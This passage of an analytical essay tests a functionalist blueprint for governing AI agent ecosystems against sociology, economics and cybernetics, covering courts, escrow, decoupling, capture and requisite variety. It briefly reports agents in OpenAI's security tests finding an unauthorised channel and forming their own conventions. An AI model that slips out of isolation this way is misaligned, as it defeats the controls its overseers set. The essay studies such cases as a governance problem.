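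In his reply to such objections in the same volume, Cohen agreed that a benefit alone explains nothing. He imagined ten communities, all close to collapse because they have no religion. A prophet visits each of them, but only one converts, and only that one survives. Its members needed a religion, but they converted because they liked the prophet's looks. A sociologist who later studied only the survivors could easily mistake their need for the cause of their conversion.

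But Cohen denied that one must know the feedback loop before accepting a functional explanation. People knew that striking a match makes it light before they knew about oxygen. Similarly, if large factories appear whenever they would be cheaper and not otherwise, we can reasonably conclude that their cheapness explains them, even if nobody yet knows how. Cohen called for a general law that a feature appears whenever it would have the benefit. He also described several possible mechanisms. People may foresee the benefit and act on it, competition may select for it, or a practice may adapt gradually through use.

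Elster conceded that this was hard to fault in principle, but he still had practical objections. The most damaging was that historians have too few cases to establish such a law. Capitalism, for example, arose only once. *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* (Schwartz 2022) argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms gives functional explanation a better defence than Cohen's laws do. The shortage of cases is acute for agent ecosystems. Ruan scored only one ecosystem, and it would take dozens to establish a law that ecosystems develop courts whenever they need them, or fail when they lack them.

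### Why design escapes part of the criticism

Ruan offers a functional blueprint, not an explanation of why any court exists, so objections to functional explanation may not apply to it, and Elster's largely does not. Elster required a feedback loop as a substitute for intention because nobody had planned the institutions in question, but a designer supplies that intention. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* similarly treats artifacts as an exception to the rule that a thing's function does not explain its presence. A corkscrew is in the drawer because someone made it to open bottles. Likewise, Cohen's managers could have built large factories because they knew these would be cheaper, in which case no hidden mechanism is needed to explain them.

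Intention explains why someone built the court, but not whether the court will work. Cohen's managers succeed only because their belief about costs is correct. If they had been wrong, the same intention would have explained an equally large but unprofitable factory. The designer of an agent court therefore needs evidence that it will settle disputes among these agents, which the functional argument does not provide.

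Elster's fifth condition, that an institution's benefits help maintain it through a feedback loop, becomes a practical question for the designer once the institution is running. The designer's intention explains why a court exists at launch, and the designer can pay for its first year, but something has to maintain it afterwards. If buyers who win their cases are willing to pay fees, the benefit they receive helps sustain the court. If the only beneficiaries trade once and leave, the court may run out of money even if it does excellent work.

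The problem of equivalents is greater in design than in explanation, because a sociologist can observe which of the equivalent institutions a society has, while a designer has to choose one.

### A constructed example: work that never arrives

In a hypothetical marketplace, one agent pays another $40 to translate a product catalogue, but the seller takes the money and delivers nothing. The marketplace handles 10,000 such jobs a month and sellers default on 200 of them, so buyers lose $8,000 a month. A functional checklist would list the need here as dispute resolution, but at least five different institutions might meet it.

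| Institution | What happens when the work does not arrive | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A judge examines the evidence and orders repayment | Reliable evidence, and a seller whose money is within reach |
| Escrow | A third party holds the $40 and returns it to the buyer | A test of whether the seller has delivered |
| Insurance | An insurer pays the buyer $40 from a pool of premiums | Losses that are predictable and do not all come at once |
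| Reputation | The buyer posts a bad rating and later buyers stay away | Identities that are costly to replace |
| Refund by default | The marketplace repays any buyer who complains, from the seller's balance | Buyers who seldom lie |

To compare a court with refund by default, suppose that each hearing costs $15, that the court never errs, and that dishonest buyers don't bother to sue. The 200 hearings cost $3,000 and recover the full $8,000. Refund by default also recovers the $8,000, without hearings, but each false complaint takes $40 from an honest seller. At 75 false complaints a month, honest sellers lose $3,000, as much as the court costs. The choice therefore depends on whether more than about one in 130 of the 9,800 satisfied buyers will lie.

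The price of a job matters as much. If each job costs $2, buyers lose only $400 a month, so it makes no sense to spend $3,000 on hearings to recover it. Refunds by default would remain cheaper than the court until about 15 per cent of satisfied buyers made false complaints.

Escrow spares the buyer from chasing the seller for a refund, but someone still has to decide whether the work arrived. Software can decide this for a program that must pass a fixed set of tests. For a translation, the buyer's agent normally confirms delivery, and the designer must choose who gets the money if the agent stays silent. Paying the seller means inattentive buyers will pay even for work that never arrived, while returning the money to the buyer makes a refund the default.

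An insurance premium of 80 cents a job covers the average loss before the insurer's own costs, but copies of one agent can fail together, as Reid and colleagues warned. If a faulty update makes sellers default on 2,000 jobs in one month, the insurer owes $80,000 and has collected $8,000. Reputation does not return the buyer's $40. It works by making the seller lose future business, so it fails if a seller can register under a new name for a dollar.

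These institutions also have effects beyond the dispute. If a typical job takes three days, the escrow holder has about $40,000 of other people's money at any moment, which makes it a target for thieves. A court that publishes its reasons gradually establishes what counts as an adequate translation, and buyers who never sue can use that knowledge. Comparing the two only by how many buyers got their money back would miss both effects.

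The choice of institution depends on how often buyers lie, what jobs cost, whether failures tend to occur together and how easily a seller can change identity. The checklist covers none of these facts, and most of them concern how the agents will behave once they trade. The designer may also combine institutions, for example by using escrow for every job and a court for the few disputes about quality.

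A defender of the court could object that the alternatives do not meet the whole need, because escrow cannot hear appeals or record precedents as Ruan's court would. The objection is strong in some cases, such as that of a developer whose harmless skill the registry has hidden. But the more closely the need is defined to resemble a court, the less the argument proves. Only something like a court could meet a need for impartial interpretation with recorded precedents, and whether a market in $2 translations needs precedents is still an open question.

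### The case for a checklist

Ruan has a reasonable answer to much of this. The sixteen cells are a "coverage checklist", and Ruan claims broad coverage without claiming to have proved the list complete. Ruan leaves detailed design to specialists, and argues that without a checklist they would perfect a few institutions and omit others. The cells also leave some room for choice, since Ruan treats arbitration with a human panel as one workable form of court among others.

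On these terms, the checklist is useful because it reminds designers of things they tend to forget, even if Parsons isn't right about every society. For example, a team that has spent six months on payments may never have asked what happens when the work doesn't arrive. The checklist then gives designers questions to answer, and "we use escrow, so we don't need a court for this" is an acceptable answer.

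Such answers may not count in Ruan's scoring of OpenClaw, however, because it includes only governance-specific mechanisms. An ordinary payment feature that prevents most disputes might add nothing to the court's score. Ruan lists the marketplaces where agents bid for work and settle payment as part of the economy, and gives the court zero out of four. Teaching norms to new agents also gets zero, although the companies that train language models already instil some norms before any owner starts an agent. That training may be a poor substitute for onboarding, but it is a possible equivalent that the score leaves out. Ruan does acknowledge that the score would miss a related case, in which a developer who joins both the skill registry's governance discussions and Moltbook's moderation coordinates the two informally.

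A low score can therefore mean that a need is going unmet or that something unlisted is meeting it. A new institution makes sense in the first case but not in the second, where it would add overhead and perhaps conflict with the arrangement that already works.

Counting every equivalent creates the reverse problem. If an ecosystem did well with most of the sixteen cells empty, Ruan would count it against the full plan. But a defender could search the ecosystem's customs for something that seemed to fill each empty cell, and no ecosystem would ever count as a counterexample. To prevent this, researchers would have to define each need in advance by a result, such as the share of cheated buyers who get their money back within a week. A marketplace with escrow and no court could then outscore one whose court takes a month to reach a judgment.

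## Conflict, power and informal practice under formal rules

Merton and Elster questioned whether a society's institutions can be inferred from its needs. Other critics of functionalism challenged the more basic assumption that shared values hold a society together. If their criticism also applies to AI agents, an ecosystem could have all sixteen of Ruan's institutions and still break down because its agents never agreed on what the institutions were for.

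### Dahrendorf's charge of utopianism

*Out of Utopia* (Dahrendorf, 1958) compared Parsons' social system with imaginary societies from Plato's *Republic* to Orwell's *1984*. In most utopias, everyone agrees on values, the social structure gives nobody a reason to fight, and whatever happens keeps the existing order going. Trouble comes only from an occasional misfit, such as the Savage in *Brave New World*, whose arrival the author has to attribute to chance. Dahrendorf found the same features in Parsons' work of the 1950s, where "deviants" disturb the system for reasons found in their own psychology or outside society.

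Dahrendorf's alternative was a conflict model, in which every part of a society changes continually unless something stops it, conflict is normal, and some people's power over others holds the society together. In this model, a society's values are therefore "ruling rather than common, enforced rather than accepted". He thought sociologists needed both models, and didn't claim that his explained everything.

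The two models would lead a designer to ask different questions. Suppose a marketplace needs a deadline for buyers' complaints about a translation. Buyers' agents want thirty days and sellers' agents want two. All are honest, but onboarding would not make them agree, because a longer or shorter deadline moves money from one side to the other. A designer who assumes consensus will look for a shared value that settles the deadline, while one who assumes conflict will ask which side can impose its preference and whether the losers will stay.

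Ruan's plan is only partly utopian. Dahrendorf pointed out that utopias have no parliaments where organised groups press rival claims, but Ruan's plan includes a legislature, a court and forums for stating interests. These bodies could settle a dispute about the complaint period, but they are less suited to one about the marketplace's purpose because they rank below the values pillar. For disputes about purpose, Ruan proposes a procedure for revising the values with input from the people behind the agents, but the procedure does not specify whose input should prevail.

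### Are AI agents more alike than people?

Dahrendorf's claim that values are never truly shared was about people and could be false of AI agents, because a few companies train the models that a large proportion of them run on. OpenClaw, for example, can run on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek or Gemini, so thousands of agents with different owners may have had the same training. If that training instils a preference for honesty, all of them start with it.

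Agents with the same dispositions can still have conflicting aims. Suppose two copies of one AI model negotiate the price of a used laptop, one for the seller and one for the buyer. Both are polite and neither lies, but the seller's copy holds out for $600 and the buyer's for $400 because their owners told them to. The conflict model describes this negotiation, although the consensus model describes the agents' manners well.

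An experiment could measure whether an agent's underlying model or its owner's interest has more influence on how it votes. Researchers would ask agents to vote on a rule such as the complaint period, varying the two factors separately. If copies of one model vote alike whichever side they represent, shared training is substituting for common values. If the votes follow the owners' interests, Dahrendorf's conflict model applies to agents.

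Even if likeness did produce agreement, that agreement may be weak evidence that the agents are right, because, as Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, nominally independent agents may share models, training data and systematic errors. If a hundred agents running on one model all vote to certify a skill, the vote may be little better evidence than a single agent's opinion. Designers who follow Törnberg's advice would deliberately give up some consensus by choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and by recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's.

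The American sociologist Dennis Wrong objected to the assumption that people want to do what their society's norms require. In *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* (1961), he criticised sociologists, including Parsons, for explaining social order mainly by internalisation, the process by which people make norms their own. Drawing on Freud, Wrong argued that people are social but not fully socialised, because someone who has internalised a norm will feel guilty about breaking it but may still break it.

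Wrong's reasons don't transfer directly to AI agents, which have no bodily drives for norms to restrain. But agents do have owners, whose instructions can conflict with their training. For example, an agent trained to be honest may be told to write a hundred reviews, posing as a different satisfied customer in each. Whether it refuses depends on how strongly its training weighs against the instruction.

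Ruan speculates that agents might develop "functional cathexis", internal computations that give some motives priority over others. These would be a counterpart to the emotional attachment that, for Parsons, ties people to norms. Researchers could look for them by examining a model's internal workings, whereas they can only infer a person's values from behaviour. If they find none, the plan has to rely on monitoring what agents do and enforcing rules from outside.

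### When the members agree but the institutions clash

Even complete agreement among members would not guarantee that their institutions are compatible. The British sociologist David Lockwood made this point in *Social Integration and System Integration* (1964) by distinguishing social integration, which concerns whether relations between people are orderly or full of conflict, from system integration, which concerns whether the parts of a society, such as its economy and its administration, are compatible. He thought Parsons and critics such as Dahrendorf had both concentrated on social integration.

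One of his examples, taken from Max Weber, was an empire that pays its officials in money while most of its subjects live off their own crops. The ruler has to extract cash taxes from an economy that produces little cash, a strain that exists whether or not anyone rebels. When the money runs short, officials start keeping local revenue for themselves, and the centre loses power.

An agent ecosystem could have the same kind of problem. Suppose a skill registry is funded by a fee for each skill it publishes and also checks those skills for safety. If the checks become stricter, the registry publishes fewer skills and has less money for checking. Its staff and agents could share all their values and never quarrel while the checks got steadily worse. Ruan's twelve exchange pathways address this kind of problem, because they concern what each pillar needs from the others.

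Quarrels might have given the registry an early warning. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser built on Georg Simmel's work to argue that conflict often benefits a group. It brings grievances into the open, prompts people to make new rules or revive old ones, and shows each side how strong the other is. Conflicts that cut across one another also keep a society from splitting into two camps. For example, an owner whose agents sell translations and buy illustrations could be on either side of a complaint, and so has reason to want a fair complaint rule. Coser added that conflict is much more dangerous when it concerns the basic principles of a relationship.

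These benefits may not appear among AI agents. People learn from a quarrel partly because they remember it, but an agent that begins each task with an empty memory learns nothing from a dispute unless someone records it. Agents trained to be agreeable may not complain at all. Human staff at the registry would probably complain about the checks long before a disaster, and a manager could act on their complaints. Where agents do the checking, the designer would have to create a substitute for those complaints, for instance by paying owners to report rules that work badly.

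### Parsons on change, and the neofunctionalist repair

Parsons had an account of change, although Dahrendorf called the chapter on it in *The Social System* "curiously out-of-place". By the 1960s Parsons was describing social evolution as four linked processes. In differentiation, one unit splits into more specialised ones, as when factories took over production from peasant households. The specialised units then perform better, which he called adaptive upgrading. Inclusion brings in groups that the old arrangement shut out. Value generalisation makes the society's values more abstract, so they cover a wider range of activities.

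A skill registry could develop this way. At first the same few people scan the skills, hide suspect ones and answer complaints. Later a separate panel takes over the complaints and handles them better. Small publishers that automatic hiding had shut out can return, and the rule against malware broadens into a commitment to users' safety.

This answers the charge that Parsons left no room for change. It does much less to explain who would demand the panel, who would resist it, or why the registry's owner would give up control, which are the kinds of questions Dahrendorf cared about most. Parsons also described change as moving in a known direction, which is convenient for a designer but may be wrong.

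In the 1980s, sociologists known as neofunctionalists tried to keep Parsons' framework while accepting much of the criticism of it. Jeffrey Alexander, who edited the collection *Neofunctionalism* (1985), treated integration as a possibility to investigate and equilibrium as a reference point, without assuming that real societies are in balance. Alexander and Paul Colomy later studied the groups that push for differentiation and those that resist it. In Germany, Richard Münch developed Parsons' idea of interpenetration, in which neighbouring spheres of society, such as ethics and business, shape each other without either taking over.

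Alexander and his colleagues answered most of the objection that functionalists take harmony for granted, and part of the objection that they neglect power. But their revised theory gives a designer less assurance, because if integration is only a possibility, an ecosystem with an institution for every function may still break down. Ruan's stated position is already close to this. Ruan calls the ranking of the pillars a design principle, and describes the use of Parsons' scheme for agents as a heuristic that makes no falsifiable empirical claim. The scheme therefore cannot be evidence that the full set of institutions will work.

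### Does enforcement by code make consensus unnecessary?

Ruan acknowledges the objection that Parsons' theory assumes integration, but replies that the plan does not rely on agents to comply willingly. Parsons could count on people to follow many norms they had absorbed. Where agents lack that commitment, Ruan would use certification, monitoring, deposits and rules enforced by cryptography instead.

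Rules written in code can bind agents whether or not the agents accept them, which is a good reply to the claim that order requires agreement. However, this is what Dahrendorf meant by constraint, so the reply accepts his conflict model. To answer his question about whose values rule, we then have to ask who writes the code.

Code can also enforce only what it controls. A smart contract can withhold a deposit, but it can't detect that a friendly message is the start of a fraud. It also executes mistakes in its code as reliably as the rules its designers intended. In 2016, an attacker exploited such a mistake to drain money from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts.

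Hostile operators are the hardest case because someone who built an agent to steal will not correct it for stealing. The registry can only make theft expensive. Suppose an attack brings in $5,000 on average, and the registry catches half the attackers after they have moved the money. The expected penalty is half the deposit, so the deposit has to exceed $10,000 before attacks become unprofitable. Few hobbyists would put up that much to publish a free train-booking skill. A $100 deposit would keep the hobbyists, but it would not deter attackers, who would expect to lose only $50 per attack.

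Catching nine attackers in ten would lower the necessary deposit to about $5,600, which is still too much for most hobbyists. Delaying payouts would help more, because the registry could then recover stolen money. But an attacker who wants to sabotage the ecosystem and doesn't care about profit may accept losing any deposit.

### Decoupling

Members of an institution can depart from its formal rules where code does not enforce them. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) called this gap between formal rules and practice decoupling, and explained why it can last for years. They described an organisation's formal structure as "a blueprint for activities", and asked why organisations adopt such structures even when the structures do little to coordinate the work.

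Their answer begins with legitimacy. Some structures come to be seen as the proper way to run an organisation, and courts, insurers and investors may regard an organisation without them as negligent. Companies therefore set up safety departments and personnel offices, and commission economic forecasts that may go unread. Similarly, suppose insurers come to expect a person to approve every large purchase by an AI agent. A marketplace adopts this rule for purchases over $100, and its premiums fall before anyone knows whether the reviews prevent bad purchases.

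The rule then gets in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and organisations also adopt contradictory rules from different sources. In the marketplace, each owner receives forty approval requests a day, many for offers that expire within minutes. The marketplace has also promised its sellers quick decisions.

The marketplace can't drop the rule without losing the insurer, or enforce it strictly without losing customers. So it doesn't check how long owners spend reviewing, and they click "approve" without reading. Meyer and Rowan observed the same avoidance in established organisations, such as hospitals that tried to ignore information on cure rates.

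Outsiders usually go along with this, because they too have a reason not to examine the gap between the formal rule and actual practice. Accrediting agencies and governments tend to accept credentials at face value, since inspection is less comfortable and might destroy confidence. The marketplace's insurer can likewise tell its own auditors that a person approves every large purchase.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as simple fraud. Committed staff often make things work backstage, sometimes by breaking the organisation's rules, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether the overall result was better or worse. Enforcement by code closes the gap between rules and practice by removing staff's discretion. A smart contract will enforce a badly drafted rule even when it blocks an urgent and harmless purchase that a sensible clerk might have found a way to allow.

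### Detecting decoupling among agents

A researcher looking for decoupling in an agent ecosystem would compare the text of a rule with logs of what agents and owners do. Meyer and Rowan's explanation applies to a gap between the two if the organisation also gains support from having the rule and avoids learning whether anyone follows it.

Moltbook's rule that only agents may post only partly fits this pattern. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz found he could pose as any agent on the site and edit any post, and said nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. The rule attracted support because the site's whole appeal was being a social network for agents. But Moltbook patched the security flaws and added a puzzle to keep people out, so the problem seems to have been weak enforcement more than a wish not to know who was posting.

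Törnberg applies the idea to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's security tests found an unauthorised channel and developed their own conventions. Their practice departed from the formal arrangement, but the legitimacy part of the explanation fits less well because isolating the agents had an obvious practical purpose.

Decoupling should be most common where results are hard to inspect. Meyer and Rowan contrasted carmakers, whose customers can examine each car, with schools, whose graduates are much harder to prove defective. Similarly, users will soon notice if a registry certifies a train-booking skill that can't book trains, but an empty certificate of alignment with human values could go unchallenged for years. The values pillar, which Ruan ranks above all the others, therefore contains the institutions most prone to decoupling.

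Ruan's scoring could miss rules that people ignore in practice. It gives a point for written values or principles, which are the easiest part of an institution to adopt for show. A mechanism can count as operating after a single documented case, even if people ignore it in the next thousand. A stricter test would measure how often the rule changes the outcome. For example, the marketplace's insurer could plant a hundred obviously bad purchases among the approval requests and count how many the owners reject.

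### Who decides what counts as a working institution?

Ruan calls an institution operative if taking part has enforceable consequences, it has documented procedures for changing its rules, and it punishes non-compliance. These criteria favour formal bodies. Tenants who wait ten minutes before moving a neighbour's washing have a custom that works, but it would fail the test because nobody has written down how to change it. Ruan's specification for membership also names two Ethereum standards for digital identity, which would give an advantage to companies that sell tools built on them. A platform that identified its members another way would have to argue that its method counted.

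Established organisations have long sought this kind of advantage. Meyer and Rowan noted that carmakers try to shape both the legal standards for a satisfactory car and public opinion about which cars are desirable. Rivals must then compete under rules that suit the incumbents.

Ruan treats such capture as a central design problem and proposes several defences, but acknowledges that some have failed in practice. One is quadratic voting, in which the number of credits required rises with the square of the number of votes, so one vote requires one credit and ten votes require a hundred. But a member who spreads a hundred credits over a hundred fake identities can cast a hundred votes instead of ten. Ruan cites attacks of this kind on Gitcoin Grants, a funding scheme that uses the method.

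Another defence is conviction voting, which gives a vote more weight the longer the voter leaves it in place, so that a sudden rush of votes cannot decide the outcome. Ruan reports that participation collapsed in one community that tried it. Ruan also proposes delays before constitutional changes take effect and a guaranteed right for dissenting owners to leave.

Törnberg relies more on scrutiny of the people or agents in charge. They would hold authority only while they performed well, and they would have to record their reasons and face independent appeals. But Törnberg warns that performance measures can reward conformity and entrench established evaluators.

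### Meta's purchase of Moltbook

A change of ownership can bypass all these defences. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that Meta said it was interested in how the site connected agents through an "always-on directory". Curry's *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands* (2026) found it unclear at the time whether Meta would keep the site open or take it offline for its own research. Ruan's survey had found no constitution or working legislature through which the agents' owners could have influenced that choice.

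New terms of service followed within days. Digital Today reported that the terms made users fully responsible for their agents' actions and gave the agents no legal rights. According to AI News, they replaced five simple rules with a broader legal framework. Making users responsible is close to what Ruan recommends, and one company did this in less than a week without a constitution, a vote or a blockchain. The company could presumably reverse it as quickly. The rule also works only if someone can establish whose agent did what, and Nagli's findings had put that in doubt six weeks earlier.

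In a footnote, Ruan concedes that the institutional design drawn up before the purchase did not anticipate the consequences of the sale. Ruan worries that a profit-seeking company now controls the place where agents build reputations and informal norms, and may put its commercial interests above the values those norms should serve. Ruan describes this as a general weakness of agent societies that depend on privately owned platforms.

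Large companies often buy popular start-ups, so the omission is not strong evidence that designers cannot foresee such events. A revised plan could require notice of a sale or the members' consent, or give owners the right to take their agents' records to another site. Those terms would be harder to enforce than to write. Moltbook's founders controlled the site and could sell it. A clause on ownership would have bound them only if they had accepted it in a form that a court would uphold, and founders who hope to sell have good reason to refuse such a clause.

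## What designers can know before agents interact

Anyone drafting rules for Moltbook could have foreseen a sale, but designers cannot learn other facts until the agents start interacting. Critics of planning argue more generally that good rules depend on local facts that keep changing, and that nobody can gather those facts centrally in time. They add that people adapt to rules once they are in force, so even accurate facts go out of date. If all of this is true, anyone who fixes the rules in advance will get some of them wrong, however carefully they work.

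Friedrich Hayek, James C. Scott and Robert Merton each support part of the argument, but they wrote about different kinds of ignorance, and AI agents affect some kinds more than others.

### Facts of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against planning a whole economy from the centre. He granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said they lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. A shipper can make a living by using such knowledge to fill ships, even though each piece of it is useless a week later.

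Hayek argued that statistics would not give planners the knowledge they lack. Statisticians have to group items that differ in location, quality and other details, and the right decision may depend on one of those details. Hayek also held that economic problems arise only because things change, since a good plan would keep working if the world stayed as the planners expected.

Hayek proposed leaving decisions to the people on the spot and giving them only the information they need to decide. Prices provide that information. When a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it without learning why.

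Hayek objected to an authority that directs resources, which a court or a constitution does not do. The rule that a seller who delivers nothing must return the money makes sense regardless of who is trading or what they sell. His objection therefore doesn't apply to much of a blueprint for AI agents, but it does apply to the numbers in it. The deposit needed to deter attacks on a skill registry doubles if the average gain from an attack doubles, and refunds by default are no longer cheaper than a court if enough satisfied buyers lie to get their money back.

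A designer could set the deposit by a formula instead of a fixed number, for example by dividing last quarter's average gain from an attack by the share of attackers caught. This is a sensible way to write rules when the right number is unknown, but the registry would have to measure both quantities, and it has no data on attacks it fails to detect.

### Know-how and legibility

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) uses the Greek word mētis for what people can learn only through practical experience. Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, separates this from the knowledge in Hayek's examples, such as the fact that a ship is half empty, which would be easy to write down. Someone who knows how to farm a particular hillside may be unable to explain how. Faster communication would have helped Hayek's planners gather the kind of knowledge in his examples, but it would not have given them mētis.

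Scott thought every formal scheme depends on informal know-how. The evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees stop production without walking out by following the rulebook to the letter. This works because the rules never fully described the job, and employees had been quietly filling in the rest.

Planners miss this because they need a society they can survey from the centre. Scott called such a society legible. The classic example is German forestry in the late eighteenth century. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, and Beckmann counted the nails left over to get an inventory, from which foresters could estimate the timber and revenue of the whole forest. The count left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark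 they used for medicine and the sap they made into resin. Foresters later replanted with uniform trees in rows to suit the method. Reamer recounts that the early results were impressive, but the simplified forest gradually lost its productivity and eventually began to die.

Ruan's onboarding records would make an ecosystem legible in this sense, and a fraud investigator would find them very useful. They would not include what experienced agents had learned about one another, such as that one translator does good work only if the buyer supplies a glossary.

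Scott did not oppose all planning. In Scott's account, the great disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, required four conditions at once: a simplified picture of society, extreme confidence in rational design, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. The last condition does not hold for owners who can move their agents to another platform. However, the point about work-to-rule does not depend on coercion, and it applies to any rulebook.

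Scott did not share Hayek's confidence in markets either, because a price is also a drastic simplification. In Reamer's example, someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can see how the hens live, while a supermarket shopper sees a price and perhaps a vague label. Hayek praised prices for passing on only "the most essential information", but Reamer objects that people may disagree about what is essential. The reputation scores that Ruan proposes for agents would have the same weakness, since two translators might both score 4.6, one for speed and the other for accuracy.

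### Rules that change what they govern

Foresters drew a simplified picture of the forest, then made the forest resemble it. Scott found the same thing in land registers. Officials mapped who owed tax on each plot, and once the law recognised the maps' categories, those categories became the system of ownership.

Designers can partly overcome their ignorance by changing what they govern. The political theorist Levy (2010) notes that Scott's planners, unlike Hayek's, reshape society to make it easier to know, and often learn much of what they need to administer it. A platform operator that doesn't know who is behind its agents can similarly refuse to admit any agent without a verified owner. The operator then knows more about the agents on its platform, but its own rule has selected which agents those are.

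People also change their behavior to get the most out of a rule. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a building where software checks each agent's request for heating or power before carrying it out. Every approved request uses up some of the shared capacity. If the software judges requests one at a time, agents have a reason to ask before they need anything, so that others don't get there first. Each approval follows the rule, but the rule leads agents to compete to ask first. A designer who measured demand before introducing the check therefore couldn't use that measurement to predict what agents would request afterward.

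Merton's 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* gives five sources of such surprises. People may not know the relevant facts, or may not have time to find them out. They may make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want one result so badly that they ignore the others, as when a founder who has promised to launch on Friday doesn't consider who will handle complaints afterwards. Their basic values may require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can help prevent the outcome it describes. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer, which encouraged them to organise.

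Ignorance is the only one of these five that is simply a lack of information. Better data might correct some errors, but it would not help the founder with a deadline. Merton's list therefore covers more causes of failure than Hayek's argument, but it proves less, because it explains how plans go wrong without implying that they must. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen consequences are not necessarily bad.

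### Enough responses

Even if the designer solves the problem of information completely, the institution must be able to do enough different things. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), stated this as the law of requisite variety.

Suppose a court for an agent marketplace receives between 100 and 600 complaints a day, always a multiple of 100, and knows each morning how many to expect. Every unused hearing slot costs money, so the court wants just enough slots to avoid a backlog. The table shows how many slots go unused if the court has one, three or six possible sizes.

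| Complaints | Always 600 slots | 200, 400 or 600 slots | Any round hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 unused | 100 unused | 0 unused |
| 200 | 400 unused | 0 unused | 0 unused |
| 300 | 300 unused | 100 unused | 0 unused |
| 400 | 200 unused | 0 unused | 0 unused |
| 500 | 100 unused | 100 unused | 0 unused |
| 600 | 0 unused | 0 unused | 0 unused |

With one size, six levels of demand produce six different results. With three sizes they produce two, and it takes six sizes to make the result always the same. When each level of demand would give a different result unless the court adjusts, the number of results can't be lower than the number of disturbances (here, levels of demand) divided by the number of responses (here, sizes). A court with only one size therefore can't reduce the number of results, even with perfect information.

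Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V is variety, measured on a logarithmic scale so that division becomes subtraction. D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the results. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without telling them apart. For example, if complaints can wait a few days, a queue will even out the load, and the court may manage with fewer sizes.

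People often quote a stronger version, that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this as a general rule because the rule ignores buffering. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. A daily spending cap is a similar buffer.

The law of requisite variety is a problem for blueprints that match each problem to a prepared response, as Ruan's four-step answer to malicious skills does, but not for simple rules as such. In an open ecosystem nobody can list all the disturbances, so nobody can calculate how many responses are enough. Principia Cybernetica Web concludes that a system should have as much internal variety as possible. That is risky advice for a court or a platform, because someone can abuse each additional power, such as the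 power to freeze an account.

### When learning never settles

A designer might know what every agent wants and how it learns, and still be unable to say what the agents will end up doing. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who play the same game over and over. Each has 50 possible moves. A random draw at the start sets the payoff to each player for every pair of moves, and these payoffs never change. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it as follows:

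new score = (1 − α) × old score + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves

The player then picks each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). The number α sets how quickly the player forgets past steps. When α is 1, the player remembers only the latest step, and when α is 0, every step counts equally. The number β sets how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. Experimental economists have found that rules of this type approximate how people learn in simple games.

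Players tended to settle on a fixed mix of moves when one player's gain was nearly the other's loss and memories were short, but usually not when their payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. Some pairs cycled. Others behaved chaotically: their choices never repeated, and a tiny difference at the start would grow until two runs had nothing in common. In the most extreme case, a player could favour a move for a while and later play it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Even with the exact rules and nearly exact data, a designer would soon forecast the wrong moves for a chaotic pair.

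How hard chaos is to predict depends on its number of dimensions, roughly the number of quantities that vary independently. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two moves per player, but only in few dimensions. A careful observer can often make short-term forecasts of low-dimensional chaos by looking for similar moments in the past. The chaos in Galla and Farmer's larger games could have so many dimensions that no realistic amount of data would contain a close enough match.

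Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model and calculated when players with many possible moves will reach a single stable outcome. The range of conditions under which they do shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. When the players' interests are aligned and their memories are long, they do settle, but at any of several stable outcomes, and the designer can't tell which from the payoffs alone.

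These results describe typical games with randomly drawn payoffs, and an institution's designer does not draw payoffs at random. A carefully chosen game need not be hard to learn, even though most complicated games are. Chaotic behaviour also has regularities. Galla and Farmer found that payoffs went through quiet periods and sudden bursts of change, much as prices do in financial markets. A designer who expects such bursts can include a rule for halting trading without knowing when the next one will come.

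### Predicting without the private facts

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, offers the best reply to the knowledge argument. Ghoroghi describes it as game theory in reverse. The designer starts with the desired outcome, then looks for rules under which self-interested players with private information will produce it.

A standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents want the same hour on a powerful computer. The hour is worth $100 to Ana's agent, $80 to Ben's and $50 to Cleo's, and none knows the others' figures. If each agent bids what the hour is worth to it, Ana's agent wins, pays $80 and is $20 better off.

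None of them can do better by lying. If Ana's agent bids $90, it still wins and pays $80, and if it bids $70, it loses an hour it could have bought at a profit. Ben's agent could win by bidding $110, but it would pay $100 for an hour worth $80 to Ben. An agent's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, so an honest bid is at least as good as any other, whatever the others bid.

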